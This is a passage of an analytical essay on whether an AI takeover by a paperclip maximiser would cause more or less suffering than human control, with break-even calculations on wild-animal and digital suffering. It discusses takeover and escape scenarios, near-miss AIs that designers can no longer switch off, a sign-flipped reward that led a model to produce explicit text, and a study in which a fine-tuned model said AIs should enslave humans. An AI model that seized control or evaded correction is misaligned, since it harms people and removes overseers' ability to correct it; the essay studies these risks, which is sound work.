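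The J-space did more than prepare words. In one experiment, researchers replaced the J-space pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for the country's currency before the euro, it answered the franc. But it still continued the passage in Spanish. Similarly, the model counts the characters in a line to determine when to start a new one, and this count stays out of the J-space unless a task specifically requires it.

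When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. Anthropic says in its summary that the J-space isn't involved in most of what the model does.

These results support part of Schneider's argument. A network that has mastered a routine task can do it outside the workspace, so a paperclip maximiser could presumably run a familiar process the same way. But the J-space appeared during training without anyone designing it, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that learning systems develop this kind of structure because it helps them reason flexibly. Schneider suspected that consciousness might require deliberate engineering, but if a workspace is enough for consciousness, a maximiser that trained flexible supervisors might make them conscious without trying to.

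Gurnee and colleagues measured what the model can report and reason with, which philosophers call access consciousness. They take no position on whether it has experiences, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of invited responses, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache reject the idea that experience is something beyond access. They helped to develop the workspace theory, and they say that to become conscious of information is simply for it to enter the workspace. But they see important differences between Claude and a person. Claude has no body that can produce signals of pleasure or pain, and its long-term connections don't change as a result of a conversation.

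Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long call the findings the most significant evidence of consciousness yet from research on the inner workings of language models, but they remain highly uncertain whether the models experience anything. Scientists developed the workspace theory mainly by comparing conscious and unconscious states in humans, which can miss requirements that are present in both states. If consciousness requires living neurons, for example, the experiments would not have revealed it, because every participant had them throughout.

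Even a system that has experiences might not suffer. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues observe that thinking something is bad doesn't itself feel bad. When the researchers told the model not to think about something and it failed, the word "damn" appeared in its J-space, but this doesn't show that it felt frustrated.

### Would an efficient machine use suffering?

Even if digital machines can be conscious, the optimist can argue that a paperclip maximiser would use algorithms that involve suffering only if they were the best way to do some important job. In that case, only a machine that objected to suffering for its own sake would avoid them. People who could build such an objection into an AI, and make it survive while the AI rewrote itself, could presumably have avoided building a paperclip maximiser.

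Suffering seems to be useful to animals. Heylighen gives the example of an animal that spits out a poisonous berry because it tastes bitter. The taste stands in for natural selection by stopping the animal before the poison can kill it. Tomasik thinks an agent in a complex world probably needs many rules of thumb and intermediate rewards, and that combining pleasure and pain seems to work better than using either alone.

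But he adds that agents may need intermediate rewards only until they have enough computing power to plan more thoroughly. A robot could then protect its arm because it had worked out that losing it would mean 400 fewer paperclips. Pain might be most useful to small, cheap robots that have to react faster than they can plan, though even they might manage with a signal that didn't hurt.

In a 2020 paper, *Functionally effective conscious AI without suffering*, Agarwal and Edelman outlined two ways to build a conscious machine that works well and doesn't suffer. One draws on a philosophical analysis of the sense of self, and the other on reinforcement learning. The second would have to do more than replace negative rewards with positive ones, since that change can leave a robot's behaviour unchanged. If either approach works, a machine can be conscious and useful without suffering. However,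 Agarwal and Edelman were writing for designers who want to prevent their machines from suffering, and a paperclip maximiser would use a painless design only if it produced at least as many paperclips as the alternatives.

The dilemma also leaves out ties, where a painful design and a painless one work equally well. Suffering isn't the best method then, but the maximiser has no reason to drop it and will probably keep whichever design it found first. Even a better design may not be worth looking for. Suppose developing a painless controller means making ten million fewer paperclips, but each robot that uses it saves enough resources to make one more. The maximiser would replace the painful version if it had a billion robots, but not if it had a million. Wasteful suffering is therefore more likely in early or unusual machines than in those the maximiser builds in enormous numbers. But if the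 suffering doesn't reduce the number of paperclips, the maximiser has no reason to remove it, however many robots it has.

Whether the machinery feels anything could depend a lot on where the first designs come from. Tomasik mentions that the first superhuman intelligence might be a brain upload, a working computer copy of a human brain, and that most of us would regard it as conscious. A maximiser with access to uploads might copy them to get skilled engineers quickly. It would have reason to remove any boredom and misery that slowed them down. But changing one part of a brain can upset another, so if miserable engineers designed good factories, the maximiser might decide not to risk changing them.

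## How much new suffering would cancel the gain

Even if most of a paperclip maximiser's machinery felt nothing, the small part that did feel something might suffer more than all the wild animals the machine had replaced. Tomasik's reason is that plants and animals live on the light that falls on their planet, while nearly all of a star's light misses its planets. A machine that collected this unused light could run far more computation than a biosphere does.

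Tomasik makes the argument about space colonisation in general. He thinks it unlikely that colonisers would want to reduce wild-animal suffering, or that every planet they could reach contains some. Even if both were true, he would expect total suffering to rise, because the extra energy would allow orders of magnitude more intelligent computation than biology supports now. He makes an exception only if the "suffering density" of this computation is exceedingly low.

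### How little energy a biosphere uses

Hoehler, Mankel and colleagues, in *The Metabolic Rate of the Biosphere and its Components*, estimate that photosynthesis on Earth captures about 2,800 terawatts of light and turns it into 280 terawatts of chemical energy. The plants, algae and other organisms that photosynthesise use 170 terawatts of this themselves, leaving 110 terawatts for all other life, from soil bacteria to whales. Kleidon (2012), in *How does the Earth system generate and maintain thermodynamic disequilibrium*, puts the output of photosynthesis at more than 200 terawatts, consistent with the 280 estimate.

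The International Astronomical Union (IAU, 2015) gives the Sun a nominal output of 3.828 × 10²⁶ watts. The biosphere's 110 terawatts, rounded to 10¹⁴ watts, is about one part in 3.8 trillion of that. If each of the galaxy's 100 billion stars had a planet as full of life as ours, all those biospheres together would use less than 3% of the Sun's output.

A machine could collect much of the remaining energy with a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting a star. Drescher (2026), in *Welfare Biology and AI*, describes a design by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg in which the collectors power the mining of Mercury for material to build more collectors. The mining uses up Mercury in 31 years, and the swarm turns about a third of the Sun's output into useful work. A machine that stayed on Earth could use much less energy. Fusing all the deuterium in the oceans would release only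 about half a day's worth of the Sun's output, and waste heat would make the surface unbearable long before a machine could use energy on that scale.

But a paperclip maximiser might not spend much of this energy on computation. In *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?*, Tomasik (2014) expects most agents in the long run to be artificial, and he distinguishes the computing that keeps a civilisation running from the computing it does for its own sake. Planning and robot control are examples of the first kind. People might also want the second kind, such as virtual worlds with wild animals. A paperclip maximiser would still need to plan and control robots, but it would have no interest in such worlds for their own sake, and it might use most of its energy to melt and move metal.

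So the energy argument is weaker for a paperclip maximiser than for the civilisations Tomasik had in mind. How much weaker depends on how small a share of energy spent on suffering would be enough to cancel the gain.

### A break-even calculation

Tomasik gives no formula for this, but we can turn his argument into one with some simple arithmetic of our own. Let L be the output of an average star, and let f be the share of it that the machine spends on computations that suffer. The other quantities are:

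- q, the share of stars that have sentient wildlife on a scale like the Earth's
- b, the energy use of such a biosphere divided by the star's output
- r, the time the wildlife would have lasted divided by the time the suffering computations run
- k, the suffering per joule in those computations divided by the suffering per joule in the biosphere

Suppose the computations run for a time T, and the biosphere produces s units of suffering per joule. The wildlife would have lasted for rT, so for each star the takeover removes, on average,

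q × bL × rT × s

and adds

fL × T × ks

The two are equal when

f = qbr/k

Total suffering rises if the machine spends a share larger than b on suffering computations. For a star like the Sun, b is 10¹⁴ divided by 3.828 × 10²⁶, or about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³.

| Case | q | r | k | Break-even share f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every star has wildlife | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| One star in a million has wildlife | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 1 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
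| Every star has wildlife, and the suffering computations stop early | 1 | 10⁵ | 1 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ |

If one star in a million has wildlife, the break-even amount averages 100 megawatts per star, roughly the output of a small power station.

Setting q to 1 favours the optimist. In *Accounting for Multiplicity in Calculating Eta Earth*, Zink and Hansen (2019) estimated about 0.34 potentially habitable planets per star on their most optimistic criterion. Even if all those planets had animals, q would be well below 1. But most stars are dimmer than the Sun. A biosphere like ours around a star with a hundredth of the Sun's output would make both b and the break-even share a hundred times larger.

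The value of r depends partly on how long wildlife would survive. In *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026) used a three-dimensional climate model to estimate how long the Earth could support plants as the Sun brightens. Their estimates range from 1.35 to 1.87 billion years, depending on whether plants die from heat or from lack of carbon dioxide, and on how much of either they can tolerate. Many older estimates were around a billion years. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) also finds that life on land will probably last at least another billion years, although large enough swings in volcanic activity could end it sooner. Animals might die out before plants, so a billion years seems a reasonable round number.

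An r of 10⁵ then means that the suffering computations run for 10,000 years, as they might if the machine did its painful research early and then stopped. If it spent 1% of each star's output on computation during that time, and a millionth of that computation involved suffering, f would be 10⁻⁸. This is below the break-even share of 2.6 × 10⁻⁸, so the takeover would reduce suffering. If the same machine kept going for the full billion years, it would add about 38,000 times as much suffering as it removed.

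So it matters a lot whether the suffering stops. But even a short research phase could still cancel the gain, because the Sun gives off as much energy in two hours and 20 minutes as the biosphere will use in a billion years.

A post called *The resource constraints argument* gives a reason to expect a low f. People in the far future would probably have little reason to use precious resources to recreate wild-animal suffering when they could do so many other things with them. The argument concerns AI that serves human aims, but it applies to a paperclip maximiser too. However, scarcity implies only that the share would be small, not how small. With q, r and k all equal to 1, even a share of one millionth would be nearly four million times the share that would cancel the gain.

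The break-even share is larger for a machine that never leaves the Earth. If it used all the sunlight that reaches the planet, about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, wiped out the biosphere and ran for as long as the wildlife would have lasted, the share would be about one part in 1,700 (again with k = 1). The machine could use a two-thousandth of its energy on computations that suffer and still reduce total suffering.

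### Suffering per joule

All the figures so far assume that k is 1, but nobody knows what k is. If the machine's computations can't suffer, k is 0, and the takeover reduces suffering even if the machine turns the entire galaxy into a computer, provided it doesn't hurt living creatures instead. If k is above 0 but below 2.6 × 10⁻¹³, and q = r = 1, the machine could spend all of a star's energy on these computations and still create less suffering than it ended.

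Measuring k would require knowing how much suffering the biosphere contains per joule, which is hard to estimate. Microbes use most of the 110 terawatts. Hoehler and colleagues couldn't work out how much energy wild birds, mammals and other animals that don't live in soil use, but they think it is a small fraction of the total on land. If all animals use 1% of the 110 terawatts and nothing else suffers, a computer that suffered as much per joule as an average animal would have a k of 100. If insects can't suffer either, the biosphere contains less suffering per joule and k is higher.

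There is no agreed way to compare one animal's welfare with another's. Grilo (2026), in *The metabolic rate of the biosphere and its components*, thinks an individual's welfare might be proportional to its resting energy use raised to some exponent. If the exponent is 1, a joule counts the same in every animal. If it is 0.5, an animal that uses a ten-thousandth as much energy as another counts for a hundredth as much, so each of its joules counts for a hundred times more. We can't tell from this whether the rule would apply to a computer, or what exponent to use if it did.

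We would also have to measure suffering in the machine, and we can't yet tell whether a machine suffers at all. The best we can do is assume that a simulated animal suffers exactly as much as a real one and calculate k from there. Most of the numbers below come from Drescher. About 10²⁵ animal neurons are alive on Earth at any time, mostly in nematodes and arthropods. Simulating one neuron in detail takes about 10⁷ calculations a second, and a full Dyson swarm might do 10⁴² a second. The swarm could therefore replay the last 500 million years of animal evolution in about three weeks.

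That is like running ten billion biospheres at once at their natural speed, so simulating one would take only a ten-billionth of the star's output. On these assumptions k is about 0.0026 and, with q = r = 1, the break-even share is still only 10⁻¹⁰, about 400 times higher than with k = 1.

If the machine had to simulate the animals molecule by molecule, Drescher estimates that each replay would take about 30 million years. The swarm could run only about 17 biospheres at their natural speed, and the break-even share would be about 6%. By assumption, the animals feel the same in both cases, but the machine that simulates molecules could use a twentieth of a star's energy on them and still reduce suffering overall. k differs by a factor of more than 500 million between the two levels of detail.

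Drescher points out that the machine would learn little from replaying evolution once, because chance affects the result. A million replays at the level of neurons would take the swarm about 50,000 years and contain as much animal life as 500 trillion years of the Earth's biosphere. If one star in a million has wildlife, the galaxy has about 100,000 planets with wildlife, and wildlife on them would last perhaps another 100 trillion planet-years in total. A research project at a single star could then add five times as much suffering as the takeover removed from the galaxy.

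That is the high end of Drescher's range. She thinks that if the machine simulated only a few thousand individuals in detail, the suffering might be close to or below that of today's biosphere.

Counting minds instead of joules gives another rough check. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate by Bostrom that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. The earlier count of land vertebrates and fish came to about 14 trillion. If a suffering mind in the computer counted for as much as a wild vertebrate, one suffering mind in every 700 billion would equal all of those animals. If we also count 10¹⁸ insects at full weight, it would take one in ten million. A paperclip maximiser has no obvious use for 10²⁵ minds, but even a tiny fraction of that number could include enough suffering minds to cancel the gain.

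Someone who thinks that machines probably can't suffer may still worry about the small chance that they can. Suppose there is a 99% chance that k is 0 and a 1% chance that it is 1. The expected value of k is then 0.01, so with q = r = 1 the break-even share in expectation is 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹. If the machine spent a billionth of its energy on the computations in question, the takeover would almost certainly reduce suffering, but the expected new suffering would be about 38 times the amount removed.

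### If other civilisations would come anyway

The calculation also assumes that nobody else would use the region. If aliens would otherwise settle it in a million years, r falls by a factor of a thousand. But the takeover might prevent whatever the aliens would have done with the stars.

Unless k is tiny, keeping aliens out matters far more than ending the wildlife. Suppose there is a 50% chance that aliens would come and spend a billionth of each star's energy on computations that suffer, for as long as the wildlife would otherwise have lasted. With k = 1, keeping them out would prevent about 1,900 times as much expected suffering as ending the wildlife, even if there were wildlife around every star.

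In a separate calculation, Tomasik asks when it would be better for a civilisation from Earth to colonise the region before aliens do. He assigns colonisation by a random alien civilisation a value of −1. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that humans would be more compassionate than most aliens and would do half as much harm, which gives −0.5. If human values were sure to prevail, colonising first would therefore be better whenever the probability P that aliens would come later was above 0.5.

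However, humans might lose control. Let Q be the probability that a rogue AI ends up running the colonisation, and let H be its value, so that a more harmful AI has a more negative H. Tomasik assumes that aliens are just as likely to lose control and that their rogue AIs would be as bad as ours. The expected value of colonisation from Earth is

HQ − 0.5(1 − Q)

and the expected value of leaving the region to aliens is

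P[HQ − (1 − Q)]

With Q = 0.5, colonisation from Earth is better if

0.5H − 0.25 > P(0.5H − 0.5)

Multiplying both sides by 2 gives H − 0.5 > P(H − 1). Since H − 1 is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

P > (H − 0.5)/(H − 1)

If a rogue AI does as much harm as a random alien civilisation, H is −1 and the threshold is −1.5/−2, or 0.75. If a rogue AI causes no suffering, H is 0 and the threshold is −0.5/−1, or 0.5, so colonising first would still be the better choice only if aliens were at least 50% likely to come. Tomasik doubts that anyone could defend a P above 0.75, so he doesn't think the threat of alien colonisation gives us a clear reason to go first.

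He suspects that a Q of 0.5 is too low. With Q = 0.8 and H = −1, the threshold rises to 0.9, because human compassion then has less chance to make a difference.

This isn't quite the question about a paperclip maximiser, because Tomasik's colonisers have a 50% chance of being human. If a takeover is certain, the value on the Earth's side is simply H. If we keep his assumptions about aliens, the takeover causes less expected suffering than leaving the region to them if

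P > 2H/(H − 1)

| Value of a rogue AI (H) | Tomasik's threshold for P | Threshold if a takeover is certain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | any chance of aliens is enough |
| −0.1 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| −1 | 0.75 | never better |
| −10 | 0.95 | never better |

The last column doesn't depend on how compassionate humans are, which is useful because that figure is very uncertain. Tomasik gives some reasons to think we are kinder than the average civilisation, but he admits we naturally approve of the morals we grew up with. He also thinks human colonisers might cause more of what we would count as suffering, because they would tend to build minds like their own.

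A paperclip maximiser might be much less harmful than aliens, which is what matters in that column. Tomasik imagines aliens simulating nature for science or amusement, and the maximiser wouldn't do anything for amusement. If it spent a tenth as much energy as the aliens did on equally painful computations, H would be about −0.1, and the takeover would be better if the chance of aliens were above 18%.

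Defending H = 0 by saying that computers can't feel anything is harder, because the aliens' computers wouldn't feel anything either, and their colonisation might then not be worth −1. Wild animals would also matter again, and Tomasik's calculation leaves them out by valuing uncolonised regions at zero.

The calculation also assumes that whoever reaches a region first keeps it. If aliens arrived anyway, the suffering the maximiser caused would add to the suffering they caused, and Tomasik warns that more competitors for the same part of space could make things worse.

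## Comparison with human control and with nearly human goals

If no rogue AI takes over, people may settle this part of the galaxy, with advanced AI carrying out their goals. People would be more compassionate than a paperclip maximiser, but they would also want many things it would not, such as games, pets and wild scenery, all of which could involve suffering.

Tomasik thinks there is about a 70% chance that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduced. For most ways colonisation could reduce suffering, he can think of another way it would increase suffering at least as much. But the 70% estimate compares a human-controlled future with one in which nobody from Earth colonises space. Comparing human control with a takeover requires a separate estimate of the suffering in each future.

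### Tomasik's invented estimates

Tomasik gives such estimates in his Center on Long-Term Risk essay for a typical rogue AI and for what he calls a human-inspired AI. He describes the numbers as made up. The units are arbitrary, with suffering negative and prevented suffering positive. He lists the items separately, and the totals in the last row are the sums of his figures.

| Source | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
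|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines, including robot workers | −20 | −30 |
| Laboratory experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | – |
| Wildlife that environmentalists preserve | – | −0.2 |
| Simulations of nature for environmentalists | – | −3 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | – | −100 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | – | −15 |
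| Ways of making the universe larger | −100 | −70 |
| Unknown ways to reduce suffering | – | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

Tomasik lowers his estimate of the suffering caused by experiments under human control to account for compassion, much as people now try to reduce the pain of laboratory animals. He thinks compassion might also lead people to choose more humane algorithms. He still estimates more suffering in subroutines under human control than under a paperclip maximiser, because human goals are more varied than paperclip production and tend to need computation that never stops.

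The strange projects are ones that people would consider crazy, such as an AI spending all its resources on physics to find out whether some button would give it astronomically more utility than anything else. Most projects like this would hurt nobody, but a few might involve enormous numbers of painful simulations. Tomasik puts a question mark after the −10. He adds that humans might run extreme computations too, and that theirs might contain more suffering because people are more interested in minds like their own. He doesn't include a figure for this in the human total, and adding one would make that total worse.

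The −100 for simulations that people value for their own sake covers things like violent video games with conscious monsters. It also covers suffering that nobody notices, such as a spider eating insects on the ceiling of a room where simulated people are having a party. Tomasik doesn't expect most of these simulations to contain intense suffering, but the figure is high because people might run very many of them.

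The largest item for the rogue AI is also the most speculative. An advanced AI might discover how to make the universe (Tomasik writes "multiverse") bigger, longer-lasting or able to hold much more computation, and suffering might grow as a result. Tomasik expects humans to want this too, but he gives them a smaller figure because some might object, for instance, to re-creating the Holocaust in new parts of the cosmos. The +50 is for discoveries that would let people reduce suffering in ways nobody can imagine now.

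The rogue AI's total is 18.2 units better than the human total, a difference of less than a tenth of either. A small change in one guess would reverse the order. If the guess for simulations that people value for their own sake were −80 instead of −100, the human total would be −208.2, slightly better than the rogue AI's −210.

The totals are close only because of the most speculative items. Without the items for larger universes and unknown discoveries, the rogue AI's total is −110 and the human-inspired AI's is −208.2, so a takeover would roughly halve the suffering. If we also leave out the simulations that people value for their own sake, the totals are −110 and −108.2. Tomasik's comparison on the less speculative items therefore depends almost entirely on how many painful simulations people would run for their own sake.

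We can't use invented numbers to determine which future would contain more suffering. Tomasik says that his analysis has "huge error bars" and that considerations he hasn't mentioned might outweigh all the others. But we can use the numbers to find where two people disagree. Someone who thinks that human control would lead to much less suffering has to reject the −100 or add something large to the +50, and we can then ask why.

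Tomasik's estimates also give wild animals little weight in this comparison. The optimist's whole argument is that a takeover would end their suffering, but neither column counts this as a benefit. The only entry for wildlife is 0.2 units for what people might preserve, which is less than a thousandth of the human total. But nearly all the other items involve suffering in computers. If digital minds can't suffer, most of both columns disappears, and wildlife might become one of the largest items left.

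A minimiser, such as an AI that aims to eliminate cancer, would want to shrink the universe, because a smaller universe has less room for cancer. Tomasik supposes that shrinking is half as easy as expanding, so the −100 for larger universes becomes +50, and the total for the rogue AI improves from −210 to −60. The total is still negative because this AI would also do research and use workers. He guesses that minimisers are less common than maximisers but doesn't know by how much. A sophisticated AI would plausibly have goals of both kinds.

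### Would people keep wild animals?

People might spread wildlife as well as preserve it. They could terraform a planet such as Mars, changing it until Earth's plants and animals can live there. They could also use directed panspermia, which means sending small capsules of living material to distant planets so that life can develop there. Some people think we have a duty to spread life. Tomasik quotes Marshall Savage, who wrote in a 1994 book on colonising the galaxy that refusing would be "a crime of unutterable magnitude".

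Tomasik compares this with what the philosopher David Pearce calls cosmic rescue missions, in which probes would travel to other planets to relieve wild animals' suffering. Tomasik expects spreading life to be easier than rescuing it. We know that animals from Earth can suffer, whereas nobody has found animals elsewhere, and more planets could probably support life than already have it. Environmentalists might also oppose rescue missions, and others might not want to use the energy unless they planned to mine the planets anyway. A paperclip maximiser would plan to mine them, so it would end any suffering there even without compassion.

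Horta and Rozas (2024), in *Animals and Longtermism*, share the worry that human indifference to animals could help to expand wild-animal suffering, and add that it could worsen the use of animals as resources. *Should Longtermists Mostly Think About Animals?* presents a rough model of how many wild animals exist now and will exist in the future. In this model, their total welfare overwhelmingly outweighs that of humans, even with the discounts that people often apply to animals. This is a good reason to care about what happens to wildlife, but the future part of the estimate depends on whether large numbers of wild animals will still exist.

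Humans who stayed in control may not preserve wild animals, because they would have other uses for the resources. If people eventually live as software, which needs much less energy than a body, a forest will be worth less to them than the computers and solar panels that could replace it. Even people who keep their bodies would have better ways to produce food than growing whole animals. So an ambitious AI would tend to replace wild animals whether its goal was human happiness or paperclips.

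This argument has some historical support. Many people say they value nature, but far less land is free of human activity now than two hundred years ago, because people also wanted farms, roads and houses. Terraforming may also come too late to matter. Tomasik notes that it would probably take at least thousands of years, while he expects human-level digital intelligence within a few hundred, and digital minds don't need a planet with breathable air.

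The argument is much stronger against filling the galaxy with wildlife than against keeping a little of it. Drescher calculates how much collecting area a Dyson swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun would lose by preserving the Earth's sunlight. The swarm would have to leave a thin ring empty so that no collector passed between the Sun and the Earth. The ring would take up about one part in 25,000 of the swarm's area. If the collectors could move out of the way as the Earth went by, the loss would be about one part in two billion. Even people only slightly attached to the Earth's forests could accept a loss that small.

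People could also create some new forests. If they seeded a living planet around one star in a million, they would give up almost nothing, but our galaxy would contain about 100,000 more biospheres. A 1% chance that they would do this adds 1,000 biospheres to the expected number. So scarcity makes it likely that wildlife will have only a tiny share of the future, but it doesn't make it likely that there will be less wildlife than now.

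This affects how much wild-animal suffering on Earth a takeover would prevent. If people would replace the biosphere within 1,000 years anyway, a takeover prevents at most 1,000 years of suffering, a millionth of the billion years that wild animals might otherwise last. But if there is a 10% chance that people would preserve nature for the full billion years, the takeover prevents an expected 100 million years of it. The argument that a takeover would reduce suffering in this way therefore depends on there being some chance that people would value nature enough to preserve it, and on a rogue AI not doing the same.

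People who like nature might get it from simulations, which could be better or worse for animals. Birdsong in a simulated wood doesn't have to come from a bird that can suffer. As Drescher points out, citing Bostrom, a simulation needs only enough detail to convince the observers inside it. But some people might consider a wood with unfeeling birds fake, and simulated birds could take far fewer resources than real ones. This may be why Tomasik's figure for simulated nature is fifteen times his figure for preserved wildlife.

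### Superintelligence as a remedy

So far, human control has looked good for animals mainly when people would rather use the land for something else. People could also use AI to reduce suffering deliberately. Sotala and Gloor argue that superintelligence could either cause s-risks or prevent them, much as it could make human extinction more or less likely.

A singleton, meaning a single agent or government able to control evolution, could prevent suffering that results from competition. Tomasik describes a scenario of Bostrom's in which nobody is in charge and minds compete for resources. Minds that spend time on fun and friendship lose to those that only work, so the future may belong to minds with no enjoyment in their lives, even though nobody wanted this. Bostrom suggests that only a singleton could avoid this outcome. A singleton could also forbid painful simulations and keep computing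 power away from sadists. A paperclip maximiser that ruled the galaxy would be a singleton too. It would stop the competition, but it would have no reason to forbid anything that didn't reduce the number of paperclips.

A human-controlled future could be a triumph by most standards, with nearly everyone in it happy, and still contain a vast amount of suffering. Sotala and Gloor use the term "astronomical suffering outcome" for a future in which only a fraction of the population suffers terribly, but the population is so large that this fraction accounts for many times more suffering than has ever occurred on Earth. If a star supports 10²⁵ minds, as in Bostrom's estimate, and one in a billion is in agony, then 10¹⁶ minds are in agony, more than a million for every person alive today.

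Whether an AI would care about the remaining one in a billion depends on what its makers cared about. Drescher thinks that giving the AI a goal that included minimising total suffering, weighted by how likely each creature was to be sentient, would solve most of the problem, apart from risks that arise from conflict. But she sees no reason to expect such a goal by default. An AI could discover that invertebrates suffer and do nothing about it, as people do with factory farming. She points out that we are fairly sure all eight billion other humans can suffer, yet each of us cares about the suffering of perhaps 10 to 100 of them. An AI trained on human data might likewise recognise suffering without caring about it.

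An AI could act on the values people would have if they knew more and thought more carefully, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings* describes an earlier hope that such an AI would recognise factory farming as wrong and wild-animal suffering as a serious problem. It now treats the outcome as uncertain, because the main approaches to AI safety today have nothing to do with extrapolated values. An AI has either fixed values or a disposition to do what its owners tell it. If the owners don't care about insects, an obedient AI won't help insects, however well it understands them.

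Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz made an optimistic case in *The Expected Value of Extinction Risk Reduction Is Positive* (2018). They expect our descendants to have values that present-day humans would mostly endorse after reflection, including concern for the welfare of sentient beings, and to have the technology to act on them. They see advantages in human survival even for someone who cares mainly about suffering. Our descendants might relieve suffering that already exists in space and might keep out other civilisations that would behave worse.

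The history of farming is a reason to doubt this. Someone who predicted in 1921 that moral progress would prevent any large increase in the suffering humans cause would have been badly wrong, because factory farming was still to come. Concern for animals did grow over the following century, but new technology made cruelty profitable faster than that concern spread. The same could happen with digital minds, which may attract even less sympathy than chickens because a suffering subroutine has no face and makes no noise. However, factory farming might be a unique mistake, and we can't infer from one example how often humanity will make similar ones.

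This debate is about whether humans should survive, not whether a takeover would be worse than human control. If an asteroid killed everyone, there would be no experiments or robot workers afterwards, but a rogue AI that killed everyone would still exist and could create both. So someone who thinks that human space colonisation would increase suffering can't conclude that a takeover would reduce it, because the rogue AI would colonise space too.

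Tomasik also discusses the argument that human survival has "option value". If people discover that spreading through space is bad, they can stop, and if they discover a new way to reduce suffering, they can use it. A paperclip maximiser could make the same discoveries but would ignore them. Tomasik replies that an option is useful only to someone who will choose well. He expects that most people, if they found a new source of immense computing power, would use it to run many more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. I think he is right that option value is smaller than it first appears, but it isn't zero, and only the human-controlled future has it.

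### Near misses

An AI could also be a near miss, with goals that are close to human values but wrong in some important respect. This may lead to more suffering than either an AI that carries out human goals or one whose goals are as unrelated to ours as paperclips, because a near miss's goals would involve minds like ours, but it would not treat them well.

In an example from Tomasik's Center on Long-Term Risk essay, designers want an AI to create huge numbers of happy simulated people. The AI creates them but leaves out some detail to save resources, so they aren't perfect copies of biological humans. They might have mental disorders, or be driven mad by surroundings that don't suit them. The designers can't correct the mistake because they can no longer switch the AI off. A paperclip maximiser would almost never create such people by accident, because paperclips are so different from people.

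The flaw could also be in the values themselves. Sotala and Gloor discuss an AI that gets human values mostly right but has a flaw that drastically changes the outcome. They note that people once defended suffering by appealing to values that now seem pointless. In Victorian London, for instance, some opponents of anaesthesia in childbirth argued that it might give women improper dreams. An AI that had learned its values from those people, and could never revise them, might have banned pain relief for as long as it was in control.

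Tomasik concludes that the risk of suffering may be highest when AI safety research has partly succeeded, because researchers may then be able to give the AI roughly human goals without being able to correct it. If they know very little, the AI's goals will be far from human values, and if they know a great deal, people will stay in control and can fix mistakes.

A calculation with invented probabilities shows how this could work. Suppose, as in Tomasik's totals, that an AI with alien goals causes 210 units of suffering and a successfully controlled one causes 228. Suppose also that a near miss causes 1,000.

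| Progress in AI safety | Alien goals | Near miss | Human control | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 90% | 9% | 1% | 281 |
| Moderate | 50% | 30% | 20% | 451 |
| Great | 5% | 5% | 90% | 266 |

In this example, moderate progress increases expected suffering by more than half, and great progress brings it slightly below its starting level. This pattern depends on the value of 1,000 for a near miss. If a near miss caused only as much suffering as the other outcomes, safety research would make hardly any difference to the total. The pattern also depends on how quickly researchers can get from moderate to great progress, since the danger comes from building a powerful AI between those two stages.

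A small mistake can lead to a terrible outcome if it completely reverses an AI's goal. If a programmer puts a minus sign in front of a paperclip maximiser's utility function, the machine will try to destroy paperclips, which causes no more suffering than making them. The same mistake in a utility function that accurately measures human happiness produces a machine that tries to make people miserable, with an accurate measure of their misery to guide it. An Arbital entry on "hyperexistential" risks, meaning risks of outcomes worse than extinction, argues that designers should keep an AI's goals far from any goal that would produce such outcomes. An AI built for a limited task might not need a full description of human values, which would leave no such description to reverse.

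The same entry describes a patch in which the designers add something unimportant that the AI rates as far worse than anything else, such as a sheet of paper with a particular string of characters written on it. Suppose that the best and worst outcomes for people are worth 100 and −100, and that each sheet subtracts 1,000. The AI will normally make no sheets and work on human happiness. If its goal is reversed, it gains 1,000 from every sheet and at most 100 from human misery, so it will put nearly all its effort into making sheets. It would then be very like a paperclip maximiser, which is safer in this case than an AI devoted to causing human misery.

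A reversal of this kind has happened on a small scale. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes how researchers at OpenAI were training a language model to continue text in ways that human raters liked when a code change accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of a term that kept the model's writing close to ordinary language, and the text stayed fluent. The researchers had told the raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model soon learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the training had finished.

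Nobody was hurt, and the researchers could fix the code and start again. A company would notice if a product did the opposite of what it was supposed to do, so this exact bug seems unlikely to survive until an AI is powerful enough to take over. But the case shows that a reversed goal can leave a system's other abilities intact, whereas we might have hoped that such a basic mistake would break the system completely.

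Tomasik concludes that people whose main concern is suffering could try to influence what kind of AI we would get if we lost control, even if they can't make that loss less likely. He thinks a minimiser would be vastly preferable to a maximiser. By the same reasoning, a literal paperclip maximiser might be preferable to a near miss, although few people with other priorities would find either consoling.

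### How alien would a real AI be?

A paperclip maximiser may be a poor model of an AI takeover if real AI systems tend to have goals closer to ours. Tomasik calls the model "almost certainly too simplistic", since a rogue AI might not be a unified agent with one precise goal. He uses it because nobody has developed a more realistic one.

The most capable AI systems today began as language models trained on human writing. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained one such model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. When asked about things unrelated to programming, the model sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans or gave harmful advice. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were of this kind. The effect didn't appear when the users in the training examples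 had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

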